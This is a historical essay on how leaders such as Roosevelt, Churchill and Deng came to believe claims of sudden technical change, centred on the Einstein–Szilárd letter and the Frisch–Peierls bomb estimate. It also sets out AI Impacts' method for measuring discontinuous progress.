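# How National Leaders Came to Believe in Sudden Technological Change

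## Leaders, advisers and sudden technical change

Heads of government regularly have to make decisions about technologies that they cannot evaluate themselves. A mistake usually does little harm, because most technologies improve in small steps and ministries can adjust their plans. Occasionally, though, a scientist or an official makes a much larger claim, such as that a single bomb could destroy a city, that radio waves could find aircraft far beyond eyesight, or that a new virus will fill the hospitals within weeks. The leader then has to judge the claim before the thing it describes exists or arrives, relying mostly on the word of other people. Presidents, prime ministers and dictators have faced such claims many times since the 1930s. Some acted on correct warnings, some dismissed them, and a few spent heavily on devices that never worked.

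### The people and the evidence

A *principal* is the person with authority to decide, such as a president, a prime minister, a party leader, or occasionally a service chief with a research budget. Advisers are not principals, however eminent they are. A *messenger* brings a technical claim to the principal, and is often not the person who worked it out. The messenger's standing matters more than whether they did the technical work, because a principal who cannot check the physics can still form a view of the physicist, or of an old friend who vouches for the physicist.

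People who deliver warnings also risk their reputations. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found people reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks. The participants expected that if nothing happened, others would call them alarmist and blame them for the waste. They were not presidential advisers, but advisers have, if anything, more reputation to lose.

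A messenger's evidence is often a *feasibility estimate*, a calculation of whether a device can be built, how large its effect would be, what it would cost and when it could be ready. A *demonstration* is a test or display that lets officials see an effect for themselves. An *independent review* is a check of the claim by competent people who do not depend on its author.

Estimates and demonstrations probably do not persuade everyone equally. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions, and how Neville Chamberlain's government judged Hitler's. She argues that leaders gave most weight to vivid, first-hand impressions, such as meetings with the other side's leaders, and to whatever fitted their own theories. Intelligence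 agencies relied on weapons, which they knew how to count. She studied the intentions of adversaries, so applying her finding to technology is a guess. If it does apply, figures that satisfy a committee of specialists may not persuade a prime minister.

### Measuring a break with the past

Inventors use the word "revolutionary" freely, so a stricter test is useful. *Discontinuous change* is a jump in what a technology can do that is far larger than its earlier rate of progress would predict. AI Impacts, a research group that studied past technologies for clues to the future of artificial intelligence, measured such jumps by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

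AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a simple case. Suppose that a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and that a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of ordinary progress. Five of those years really passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. In general:

jump in years = (new value − old value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

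Where a technology has grown by a steady percentage, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up to its old trend in a day has no discontinuity by this measure.

The atomic bomb is the standard example of sudden technical change. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the factor for chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every five hundred years. The first nuclear weapons had a factor of around 4,500. At the old pace, that increase of a little over eleven doublings would have taken about 5,600 years.

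AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a fuller calculation, based on records of individual explosives, and finds that the jump was worth around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than three thousand. The choice of curve matters a good deal, though. Drawing a straight line through Grace's rounded figures, instead of assuming steady percentage growth, would make the jump worth about three million years. A number like "seven thousand years" is best taken to mean only that the jump was far outside the earlier trend.

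A claim of sudden technical change means little unless it specifies what is being measured. The atomic bomb was an enormous break in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts puts TNT at roughly $10,000 a ton (1920 prices, converted to 2014 dollars) and the extra cost of one more early plutonium bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the first nine bombs. These figures are rough, and the comparison shifted quickly. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the bomb's cost per death with that of conventional firebombing, and estimates that the bomb was competitive during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950. An adviser in 1945 could therefore have truthfully told a president either that everything had changed or that a ton of explosive power still cost about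 what it used to.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of transatlantic messages. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, calling more than ten years moderate and a hundred or more large. They called a jump robust if they judged the new point to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, the share of trends in which they found them, about a third, is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

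A technology's fame was a poor guide to how sudden its effect was. Penicillin produced no ten-year jump ahead of the previous trend in American syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, though that trend was noisy. The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, was about five hundred years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic.

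Grace also notes that rockets had been gaining speed faster than aircraft for some time, though they lacked the range to cross an ocean. Anyone who followed both trends could plausibly have forecast that the speed record for crossing an ocean would jump once rockets had the range. Nobody could have forecast the atomic bomb by extending the trend in explosives. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. Advisers on the bomb therefore had to persuade leaders with only an argument from new physics, without the kind of trend that advisers on missiles could point to.

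More change also tends to follow a jump. In fourteen of the fifteen trends where the pace of progress changed sharply, Grace found that at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Explosives fit the pattern. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) gives the power of the best explosive as 4,500 times that of TNT in 1945 and five million times in 1960.

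The measure does not apply neatly to a pandemic, which has no record-breaking curve of this kind. A pandemic resembles the bomb in that the leader has to act on a projection that recent experience does not support.

### Attention, belief, commitment

An adviser may get a principal to *pay attention* to a claim, *believe* it or *commit* to it, and can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. Paying attention means giving the claim some time, and believing it means expecting it to come true. A *commitment* is the money, staff, authority or law that a principal attaches to a belief, and it is the best outward sign of that belief.

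Leaders may understand a warning and still not act on it fully. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) cites the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse as an example of the many experts who are satisfied to be "heard and understood" and do not press for action. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* describes a later failure. American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning, yet the policy response was less clear and urgent than the warning.

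Historians trace leaders' attention mainly through how they spent their time. A president who spends an hour with a physicist has one less hour for senators. *Speaking, Thinking, and Being President* (Beckmann and Kaminski, 2023) treats a president's hours as scarce capital and tests the idea on archival records from Jimmy Carter's first day to the end of Ronald Reagan's first term.

The main source for such work is the Presidential Daily Diary, which the National Archives' *Presidential Records* page describes as the official record of travel, meetings and telephone calls. For Franklin Roosevelt, the White House usher and the official stenographer kept the equivalent. These records have gaps. Gerald Ford's staff let the diary lapse for several months in 1974 and reconstructed the missing part later. Roll Call's *Presidential Office Hours FDR to Trump* (2018) explains that the available schedules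 for several presidents omit breakfasts, dinners and meetings of a few minutes, and that the schedules published by press offices list what was planned, whether or not it took place. A short conversation that changed a president's mind may therefore be missing from the record.

Belief is the hardest of the three to establish, since nobody can observe it. Yarhi-Milo's method is a good model. She asks whether a leader's assessment changed when the supposed cause appeared, and then whether the leader cited that cause in private papers as well as in public. A briefing cannot have caused a shift in a president's tone that happened a month earlier. The method needs good records, and she studied only democracies because other states' records were inadequate. Historians often have to infer dictators' beliefs from the orders they gave.

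A leader's commitment leaves the most written evidence, such as signed orders, budget lines, new committees and agencies, and staff moved from other work. *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State* (Bednar and Lewis, 2023) starts from the observation that presidents have few incentives to build up the government's capacity, which makes it more telling when one does. Governments seem to judge one another by their actions too. The political scientist Eric Min studied more than 18,000 declassified documents on the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that material actions shaped White House perceptions more than any diplomatic message did.

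The size of a commitment matters, however. Suppose a project costs C and would be worth V if it succeeded. A principal who pays for it on those grounds alone must think the chance of success is at least C/V. A principal who thinks the idea very unlikely to work might still spend a few thousand dollars on an experiment that could lead to a decisive weapon, but would not, on those grounds, take steel, factories and engineers from a war economy. Even a large outlay can have other motives, such as quieting a legislature or keeping up with an ally, and a new committee may be a polite way to shelve the matter. Orders and budgets are strong evidence of belief when they are costly and the principal defended them against someone who wanted the money.

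### Gaps in the record

Much of what people know about these decisions comes from the participants, who had reasons to tell it a certain way. According to HistoryNet's review of *In Command of History*, by the historian David Reynolds, Winston Churchill was the only long-term leader of the Second World War to leave memoirs, and he shaped them to show that he had been right. The book describes how Churchill produced the six volumes with a team of researchers, who wrote much of the text.

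A second review of Reynolds, from the Hoover Institution, describes how Churchill distorted the record. He left out the cabinet's discussion, at the time of Dunkirk, of a negotiated peace through Mussolini. He printed the gloomy part of a 1943 telegram about the Italian front but dropped the section in which Eisenhower was more optimistic. Another distortion was only partly Churchill's doing. The Attlee government let him quote his own wartime papers but not other people's, and the cabinet secretary warned that readers might conclude that "no one but he ever took an initiative". This gap is especially serious for the study of persuasion, because the missing papers are the ones in which advisers did the persuading. Advisers' own memoirs have the opposite fault, and present many minor meetings as turning points.

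Secrecy also leaves gaps in the record. Churchill could not mention Ultra, the British reading of German coded signals, although it was the source of much of what he knew about German plans. Secrecy hides rejected advice more than accepted advice. A project that a leader approved produced files, a staff and eventually an official history, while a proposal that a leader turned down may survive only as one memorandum in a closed archive, or not at all. Warnings that advisers kept to themselves, as Caviola and colleagues' participants would have, were never written down.

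The worst problem is the choice of cases. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows that studying only cases with the same outcome can mislead researchers. Scholars had looked at a handful of fast-growing economies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, noticed that all of them kept their workers under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among a group of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, where many slow-growing countries also repressed labour, the figure fell to 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth.

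The same problem arises in studying Roosevelt and the bomb. A trusted messenger, a confident calculation and the fear of a rival may all be present, but if a charlatan also had a trusted friend at court and a confident calculation, these factors help explain how leaders are persuaded, whether or not the claim is true.

The literature makes this hard to check, because historians of technology have mostly written about what worked. Coopersmith argues in *The Elephant in the Room* that this focus has given a simplified picture of how technologies develop. A text in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a congress of historians of science, technology and medicine, traces this complaint to a 1959 article by Howard Mumford Jones and adds that studies of failure stayed marginal for decades afterwards.

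Studying only the successes gives a biased sample, and adding cases of ignored warnings and of leaders who believed in things that did not work corrects only part of the bias. The largest group of cases must be the bad ideas that officials correctly rejected, and hardly anyone has written their history. Without those cases, nobody can say how often a confident messenger with a startling claim turns out to be right.

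### The main cases

The table lists the main cases by date. The last column gives the first notable commitment that followed the evidence, which was not always the leader's first step on the subject.

| Year | Principal | Messenger | Evidence shown | First commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Hugh Dowding, Air Ministry research chief | Robert Watson-Watt | Calculation, then a field test | Funds for experimental radar work |
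| 1939 | Franklin Roosevelt | Alexander Sachs | Einstein–Szilárd letter | Advisory Committee on Uranium |
| 1941 | Winston Churchill | Lord Cherwell | British estimate for a uranium bomb | Approval of a bomb project |
| 1941 | Franklin Roosevelt | Vannevar Bush | The same British estimate | Faster research under a small policy group |
| 1945 | Joseph Stalin | Soviet physicists and spies | Hiroshima | Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria |
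| 1948 | Juan Perón | Ronald Richter | A promise of controlled fusion | Laboratory on Huemul Island |
| 1957 | Dwight Eisenhower | Science advisers | Sputnik in orbit | A full-time White House science adviser |
| 1983 | Ronald Reagan | General John Vessey | The film *WarGames* | Directive on computer security, 1984 |
| 2005 | George W. Bush | John Barry, as author | *The Great Influenza* | National pandemic strategy and funding request |
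| 2020 | Donald Trump | Health and security officials | Reports from China, intelligence briefings | Limits on travel from China |
| 2020 | Boris Johnson | Scientific advisers | Epidemic models | Restrictions on social contact |
| 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Government advisers | Briefings on new AI models | £100 million AI taskforce |
| 2023 | Joe Biden | White House staff | Chatbot, fake images, cloned voices | Executive order on AI |

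## How the Einstein–Szilárd letter reached Roosevelt

The warning about atomic bombs that Franklin Roosevelt heard in October 1939 began with Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist who had left Berlin two months after Hitler took office. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could split an atom and make it release two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and the number of atoms splitting would double at each step. But he knew of no element that behaved this way. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that people who thought Szilárd was a crank in the mid-1930s were perhaps right to.

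In January 1939 Szilárd learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March, in one afternoon at Columbia University, he and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Much of what historians know about the following months comes from Szilárd's *Reminiscences* (1968), transcribed from tapes he made about twenty years after the events.

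Before that experiment, Szilárd had wanted Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, to keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilárd and the physicist I. I. Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said the chance of a chain reaction was remote, about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that he would not call it remote if a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying. Szilárd thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

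The physicists tried the government's ordinary channels first. In March 1939 Fermi explained uranium to a Navy committee, which asked him to keep it informed and did nothing more. Szilárd later heard that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser at the meeting, had telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilárd asked Gunn for research money, and Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such work.

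### From Belgium to the White House

That month Szilárd calculated that uranium embedded in graphite looked promising for a chain reaction. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, began to worry that Germany would buy the uranium that Belgium was mining in the Congo. Szilárd remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so the two men drove to Long Island, where Einstein was spending the summer.

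Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction, but he understood it quickly and agreed to help. He was reluctant to write to the queen of Belgium and proposed writing to a Belgian minister he knew. Wigner objected that refugees should not approach a foreign government without telling the State Department. According to HistoryNet, they decided to write to the Belgian ambassador and send a covering letter to the State Department, which would have two weeks to object. Szilárd later said the plan showed how "green" they were.

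Uneasy about it, Szilárd consulted Gustav Stolper, a refugee economist, who sent him to Alexander Sachs. Sachs was an economist at the Lehman Corporation, an investment company, and had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. He told Szilárd not to bother with departments and agencies, and said he would deliver the letter himself if Einstein would write to Roosevelt.

Several drafts followed. According to Stoff's *The "Einstein Letter"* (2011), Szilárd wrote one in his bathtub, another came out of a second visit to Einstein, and two more followed discussions with Sachs. Nobody knew how much a president would read, so Szilárd sent Einstein a long version and a short one. Einstein signed the long one, which is dated 2 August 1939. Szilárd did most of the drafting, but Einstein contributed more than his signature.

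Szilárd had good reason to want a more famous signature. That October he asked Union Carbon and Carbide, a chemical company, to lend him some graphite. The company's representatives had been expecting Fermi. Szilárd left feeling that he had convinced nobody, because "I was a foreigner and my name was not so well known". The company offered to sell him the graphite rather than lend it.

### What Einstein signed

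In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, which runs to about two typed pages, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt it was "almost certain" that physicists could set up a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He was less confident about weapons, calling powerful bombs "conceivable" but "much less certain". He wrote that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that it might also be too heavy for an aircraft.

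Those two estimates differed because a pile of uranium and graphite runs on slow neutrons and a bomb needs fast ones. Slow neutrons split uranium most readily, and graphite slows neutrons down, so a pile could produce heat and radioactive elements. But each step of its chain reaction would take about a thousandth of a second, and the pile would overheat and come apart before much of the uranium had split. If every split atom leads to two more, about eighty steps would split roughly a kilogram of uranium, and fast neutrons can complete them in less than a millionth of a second.

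In August 1939, nobody knew whether a chain reaction with fast neutrons was possible. Szilárd called it "an open question" in the *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939), a technical paper for the president that Sachs delivered with Einstein's letter, but he believed that if it worked, bombs would be easy to build. He also doubted that anyone would make a serious effort to secure uranium until physicists had visibly demonstrated a chain reaction. He urged a large experiment as soon as possible, in effect asking for the money to stage such a demonstration.

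The passage on Germany was the most suggestive part of the letter and rested on the least evidence. Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He thought this might be because a senior German diplomat's son, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb.

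Later summaries made the warning stronger. After the war, Sachs told a Senate committee about the letter. According to JTA's *Einstein Revealed as Prime Mover in Development of Atomic Bomb*, a news agency report on his testimony, Einstein informed the president that the Germans had made considerable progress, but the letter does not claim this.

Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps without an official post, to keep in touch with the physicists. This person would keep the departments informed, look into a supply of uranium ore, and help find money for the experiments from private donors and industrial laboratories. The letter asked for neither a bomb project nor government funds, so Stoff overstates its scope when he calls it "a master plan for what became the Manhattan Project".

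### The October meetings

Szilárd gave the papers to Sachs in mid-August, but Sachs did not deliver them for nearly two months. The usual explanation is that the German invasion of Poland on 1 September filled the president's schedule. The Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) adds that Sachs feared the letter would be overlooked or misunderstood, and waited until he could present it in person. Szilárd saw this only as delay, and he, Wigner and Edward Teller, a third Hungarian physicist, decided to give Sachs two more weeks before looking for another messenger.

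*Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, states that Roosevelt saw Sachs more than two months after receiving the letter. That is almost certainly a mistake. The cover sheet of Szilárd's memorandum is marked "Submitted to the President October, 1939", and the other accounts agree that Sachs brought the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October.

Sachs believed that public men were too tired of print to absorb a document, so he wanted the material to reach Roosevelt "by way of the ear", as Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) quotes him. "No scientist could sell it to him," he said. He began his presentation with power stations and medicine before turning to bombs.

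Accounts differ on how the president responded. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt remarked at this meeting that Sachs wanted to see that "the Nazis don't blow us up", then called in his aide, General Edwin Watson, and told him the matter required action. According to OSTI, Roosevelt was noncommittal on 11 October and worried about finding the money, but was convinced over breakfast the next morning.

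Sachs's own story, which the journalist Robert Jungk printed in the 1950s, is more dramatic. After a sleepless night, Sachs told Roosevelt over breakfast that the American inventor Robert Fulton had offered Napoleon a fleet of steamships that could land an army in England in any wind. Napoleon thought ships without sails were absurd and sent him away. Roosevelt then called for a bottle of brandy from Napoleon's time, poured two glasses, and gave Watson his order.

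The surviving documents support only the outline of this story. Oettinger, in *Atomic Letters*, lists the papers in the Roosevelt Library by date, including a letter from Sachs to the president on 11 October, a note from Roosevelt to Watson on the 13th, and Watson's letter to Einstein on the 17th. These dates fit a decision on either the 11th or the 12th, and the White House schedules cannot settle which because breakfasts are missing from them. The details about Napoleon and the brandy seem to rest on Sachs's word alone, and he had an obvious interest in a story that credited him with changing the president's mind. Roosevelt gave Einstein a simpler reason in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), writing that he had found the data "of such import" that he had set up a board to investigate.

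Even if Sachs did tell the story, it was a poor argument. Fulton did run an experimental steamboat on the Seine in 1803, but it moved at about walking pace and could not have carried an army across the Channel. A year earlier, an engineer had proposed that Napoleon dig a Channel tunnel for horse-drawn coaches. An adviser could have cited that proposal to argue that rulers should send inventors away.

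### A committee and $6,000

Roosevelt's board became the Advisory Committee on Uranium. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and Colonel Adamson of the Army and Commander Hoover of the Navy served with him. Einstein had suggested one trusted person who could work informally, but the committee consisted of three officials who had no particular reason to believe in the idea.

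The Advisory Committee on Uranium first met on 21 October 1939, with Szilárd, Wigner, Teller and Sachs present. The physicists had planned to ask only for the government's blessing, which would help them raise private money, but somebody brought up costs, and Adamson, the Army's representative, asked how much they needed. Szilárd said $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 with later experiments.

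By Szilárd's account, Adamson then lectured them that it usually took two wars to learn whether a new weapon was any good, and that in any case troops' morale won wars. Wigner replied very politely that he was interested to hear this, since he had always supposed the Army needed so much money for weapons. Perhaps, he said, the government could cut the Army's budget. Adamson told him that he could have the $2,000. Szilárd was on the winning side of this argument and may have improved the story, but other records confirm that the military did pay a sum of this size.

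Five days later Szilárd sent Briggs a more careful request, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939). The full experiment would need about 100 tons of graphite, costing $33,000 or more, and up to 20 tons of uranium oxide, costing about $100,000. He admitted that he could not predict whether it would succeed, because nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and he proposed measuring that first. A large value would rule the experiment out, and a very small one would clearly justify it. If the answer fell in between, he thought the government should take the risk, since even a failure would show that other countries could not easily get a chain reaction either.

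The committee's report to Roosevelt, dated 1 November, named both atomic power and an atomic bomb as possibilities. It recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The oxide alone would have cost about $250,000 at the price Szilárd had quoted, but the Army and Navy provided only $6,000, in February 1940. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official history, released in August 1945, puts spending on graphite and cadmium at only about $3,200 before a larger contract took effect in November 1940.

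At first, the committee represented almost no commitment from the government. Szilárd heard nothing from Washington for months, and he claimed that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

Szilárd then tried pressure. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper describing how to build a chain-reacting pile, and suggested to Einstein that they tell the government he would publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action. Einstein wrote to Sachs, who passed the letter to the president on 15 March. Roosevelt replied on 5 April, proposing another committee meeting and adding that he would "always be interested to hear the results".

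Briggs tried to keep Szilárd and Fermi out of that meeting, saying the matter was secret, though they had produced the results under discussion. Sachs lost his temper, and both men attended on 27 April. On 11 May, the day after Germany invaded Belgium, Sachs wrote to Roosevelt again, warning that the United States might now lose the Congo's uranium. He asked for more money and a proper organisation to run the work.

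A month later Briggs told a group of scientific advisers that he was dissolving the group, because Congress might investigate if the project failed on the advice of people who were not citizens or had only recently become citizens. According to Szilárd, the work then stood still for another six months. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), his notes for a talk with the government's science chief, he was still complaining that administrators had "crippled" the work from the start.

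### Would the bomb have come anyway?

The letter is famous partly because the government publicized it. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, points out that the government inserted the letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report. Linking the bomb to Einstein, the world's best-known scientist and a famous pacifist, helped to justify it.

Wellerstein doubts that much would have changed without the letter. Roosevelt had heard of fission before October 1939, and the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into uranium. If Briggs's committee had not existed, Wellerstein thinks some other part of the government would soon have created a similar one. By early 1941 the committee had failed to convince the government's senior scientists that a bomb was worth attempting. Instead, Britain's MAUD report persuaded Vannevar Bush, by then in charge of American war research, to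 take the matter to Roosevelt in October 1941. Wellerstein admits that he puts this more strongly than most historians do, though he does not expect specialists to find it very controversial.

The spending figures support him. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

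Defenders of the letter reply that it opened a channel that others later used. OSTI calls Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. In June 1940 Roosevelt put Briggs's committee under Bush's new research organisation, which awarded the contracts. In the spring of 1941 Briggs asked for an outside review, and the National Academy of Sciences produced three reports. When Bush went to the president, laboratories were already at work and independent review was under way.

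But the same channel was also an obstacle. According to Wellerstein, Briggs did not pass the British report on, and a British physicist had to cross the Atlantic to find out what had happened to it. Bush could get the president's attention in 1941 because of his office, which had nothing to do with Einstein.

The better argument that the letter mattered concerns graphite. The $6,000 paid for the measurement Szilárd had wanted, which showed by May 1940 that carbon absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had feared. Fermi's team used graphite in the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, and larger graphite reactors made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Somebody else would probably have paid for the measurement within a year or so. My best guess is that the letter saved months on the plutonium route and almost no time on the uranium bomb, whose prospects the British transformed.

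### Bohr, Churchill and Deng Xiaoping

Two later approaches help show what Sachs's method contributed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned how far the Allied bomb project had advanced. He concluded that an arms race with the Soviet Union would follow unless Britain and the United States told Stalin about the bomb before using it and opened talks on controlling it.

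Bohr had better access than Szilárd did. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's atomic work, and the president of the Royal Society both supported him. On 16 May 1944 Bohr met Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, at Downing Street. The meeting lasted about half an hour and went badly. Churchill and Cherwell spent part of it arguing with each other, and Bohr, who spoke softly and at length, never made his case. When Bohr asked if he could write instead, Churchill said he would be honoured to have a letter, provided it was not about politics.

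Anderson had already put Bohr's proposal to Churchill clearly in writing that March, and Churchill had written "on no account" beside the suggestion of telling the Russians. Historians often blame Bohr's manner for Churchill's refusal, but a better speaker would probably have been refused sooner. In August Bohr had a long and friendly talk with Roosevelt and came away hopeful. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to have officials look into Bohr's activities in case he leaked information.

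According to CERN Courier, Szilárd wanted to see Roosevelt in March 1945 about the long-term consequences of the bomb, and he again asked Einstein for help. Einstein wrote a letter vouching for Szilárd's judgement, though secrecy prevented Szilárd from telling him what he wanted to discuss. Roosevelt died on 12 April without seeing the letter.

The letter that four Chinese scientists sent to Deng Xiaoping on 3 March 1986 did far better. Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun were senior figures in optics, nuclear physics, satellite control and electronics, and between them had worked on China's nuclear weapons and satellites. They argued that the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for shooting down missiles, and Europe's Eureka research programme would leave China far behind. They wrote that China could not compete in every field, but that small teams of experts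 could keep up in a few.

By the usual account, Deng's son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, carried the letter to him. On 5 March Deng wrote on it that the government should decide quickly, and told the premier to bring experts and officials together. About two hundred specialists then spent months choosing the fields. In November the leadership approved what became the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter, with a budget of about 10 billion yuan over fifteen years. Most of this story comes from participants and official histories, which tend to show a wise leader acting at once, but the program did receive real funding.

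Access clearly mattered in 1939. Fermi, a better physicist than Sachs, had explained much the same physics to the Navy in March and received nothing. Sachs, a friend of the president, obtained a committee in ten days. But access was not enough for Bohr, who later met two heads of government within about three months, achieved nothing and ended up under suspicion.

A leader has to trust an adviser on the specific question at hand. Roosevelt relied on Sachs only to judge that the subject deserved an hour of his time, and on Einstein's reputation for the physics. Deng relied on four men who had already delivered weapons and satellites. Churchill had no reason to question Bohr's physics, but Bohr was asking him to accept a view of Stalin, and Churchill saw no reason to listen to a physicist about that.

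The requests also differed in how much they committed each leader. Roosevelt could quickly appoint a committee and later ignore it, which he more or less did. Deng could order a study before he committed any money. Churchill could not have taken the secret back once Stalin had it. Anderson's minute was as definite as anything Sachs carried, so a definite request seems to help mainly when the first step is small and reversible. But a leader may then take that step and stop there. Szilárd asked for $2,000 worth of graphite and approval, and for most of the next two years he got little more.

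## How a feasibility estimate moved Churchill and Roosevelt

Einstein's letter had warned that a uranium bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. Seven months later two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch from Vienna and Rudolf Peierls from Berlin, calculated that the bomb's core might weigh less than a kilogram. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens. Officials let them study nuclear physics because they thought it less sensitive than radar, according to the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

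A lump of uranium explodes only if it is large enough. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit another nucleus, and the chain reaction dies out. The *critical mass* is the amount at which the neutrons gained from fission just balance the neutrons lost. Peierls had published a formula for it in 1939 without putting in any numbers. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the result for natural uranium was tons. Around February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls about the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium.

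### The golf ball

To use the formula, they needed to know how easily a fast neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. Physicists express this as a *cross-section*, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, and measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The larger the cross-section, the shorter the *mean free path*, which is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus.

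Nobody had measured the cross-section of pure uranium-235 for fast neutrons, because nobody had any pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, argued that almost every collision would cause fission and assumed a value of 10 barns. They took the density of the metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which means about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre. Then:

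mean free path = 1 ÷ (nuclei per cm³ × cross-section) = 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path, or 2.1 cm. A uranium sphere of that radius is the size of a golf ball and would weigh about 600 grams.

They also estimated the explosion. A fast neutron covers 2.6 cm in under three billionths of a second, so the number of neutrons would nearly triple every four billionths of a second. The reaction stops when the metal has expanded enough for the neutrons to escape. Their rough formula was:

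energy = 0.2 × M × (r/τ)² × (√(r/r₀) − 1)

Here M is the mass, r the radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the neutrons multiply by 2.7. The term r/τ is roughly the speed at which the metal has to fly apart to end the reaction, so the formula is a version of mass times speed squared. For a 4.7 kg sphere, it gives an energy equal to about 10,000 tons of TNT. Lestone, Rosen and Adsley (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, point out that many reprints extend the square root over the "−1" and print an energy a hundred times too large. Nobody now seems to know how the two men arrived at the 0.2.

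### An error of five hundred

The cross-section was badly wrong. The modern value is about 1.24 barns, roughly an eighth of what Frisch and Peierls assumed. The critical radius is proportional to the mean free path, which is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. So, if nothing else changes:

critical mass ∝ 1 ÷ (cross-section)³

Making the cross-section eight times smaller therefore makes the critical mass more than five hundred times larger, and 600 grams becomes about 300 kg. The true figure for a bare sphere is 46 kg because other errors had made the estimate too high. Uranium metal is denser than Frisch and Peierls assumed, at nearly 19 g/cm³, so its nuclei are closer together and the mass falls to about 200 kg. They also ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it and so spends longer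 inside the sphere. Fission also releases slightly more neutrons than they supposed. With these last two corrections, the critical radius is about half a mean free path instead of 0.8, and the mass falls to around 50 kg.

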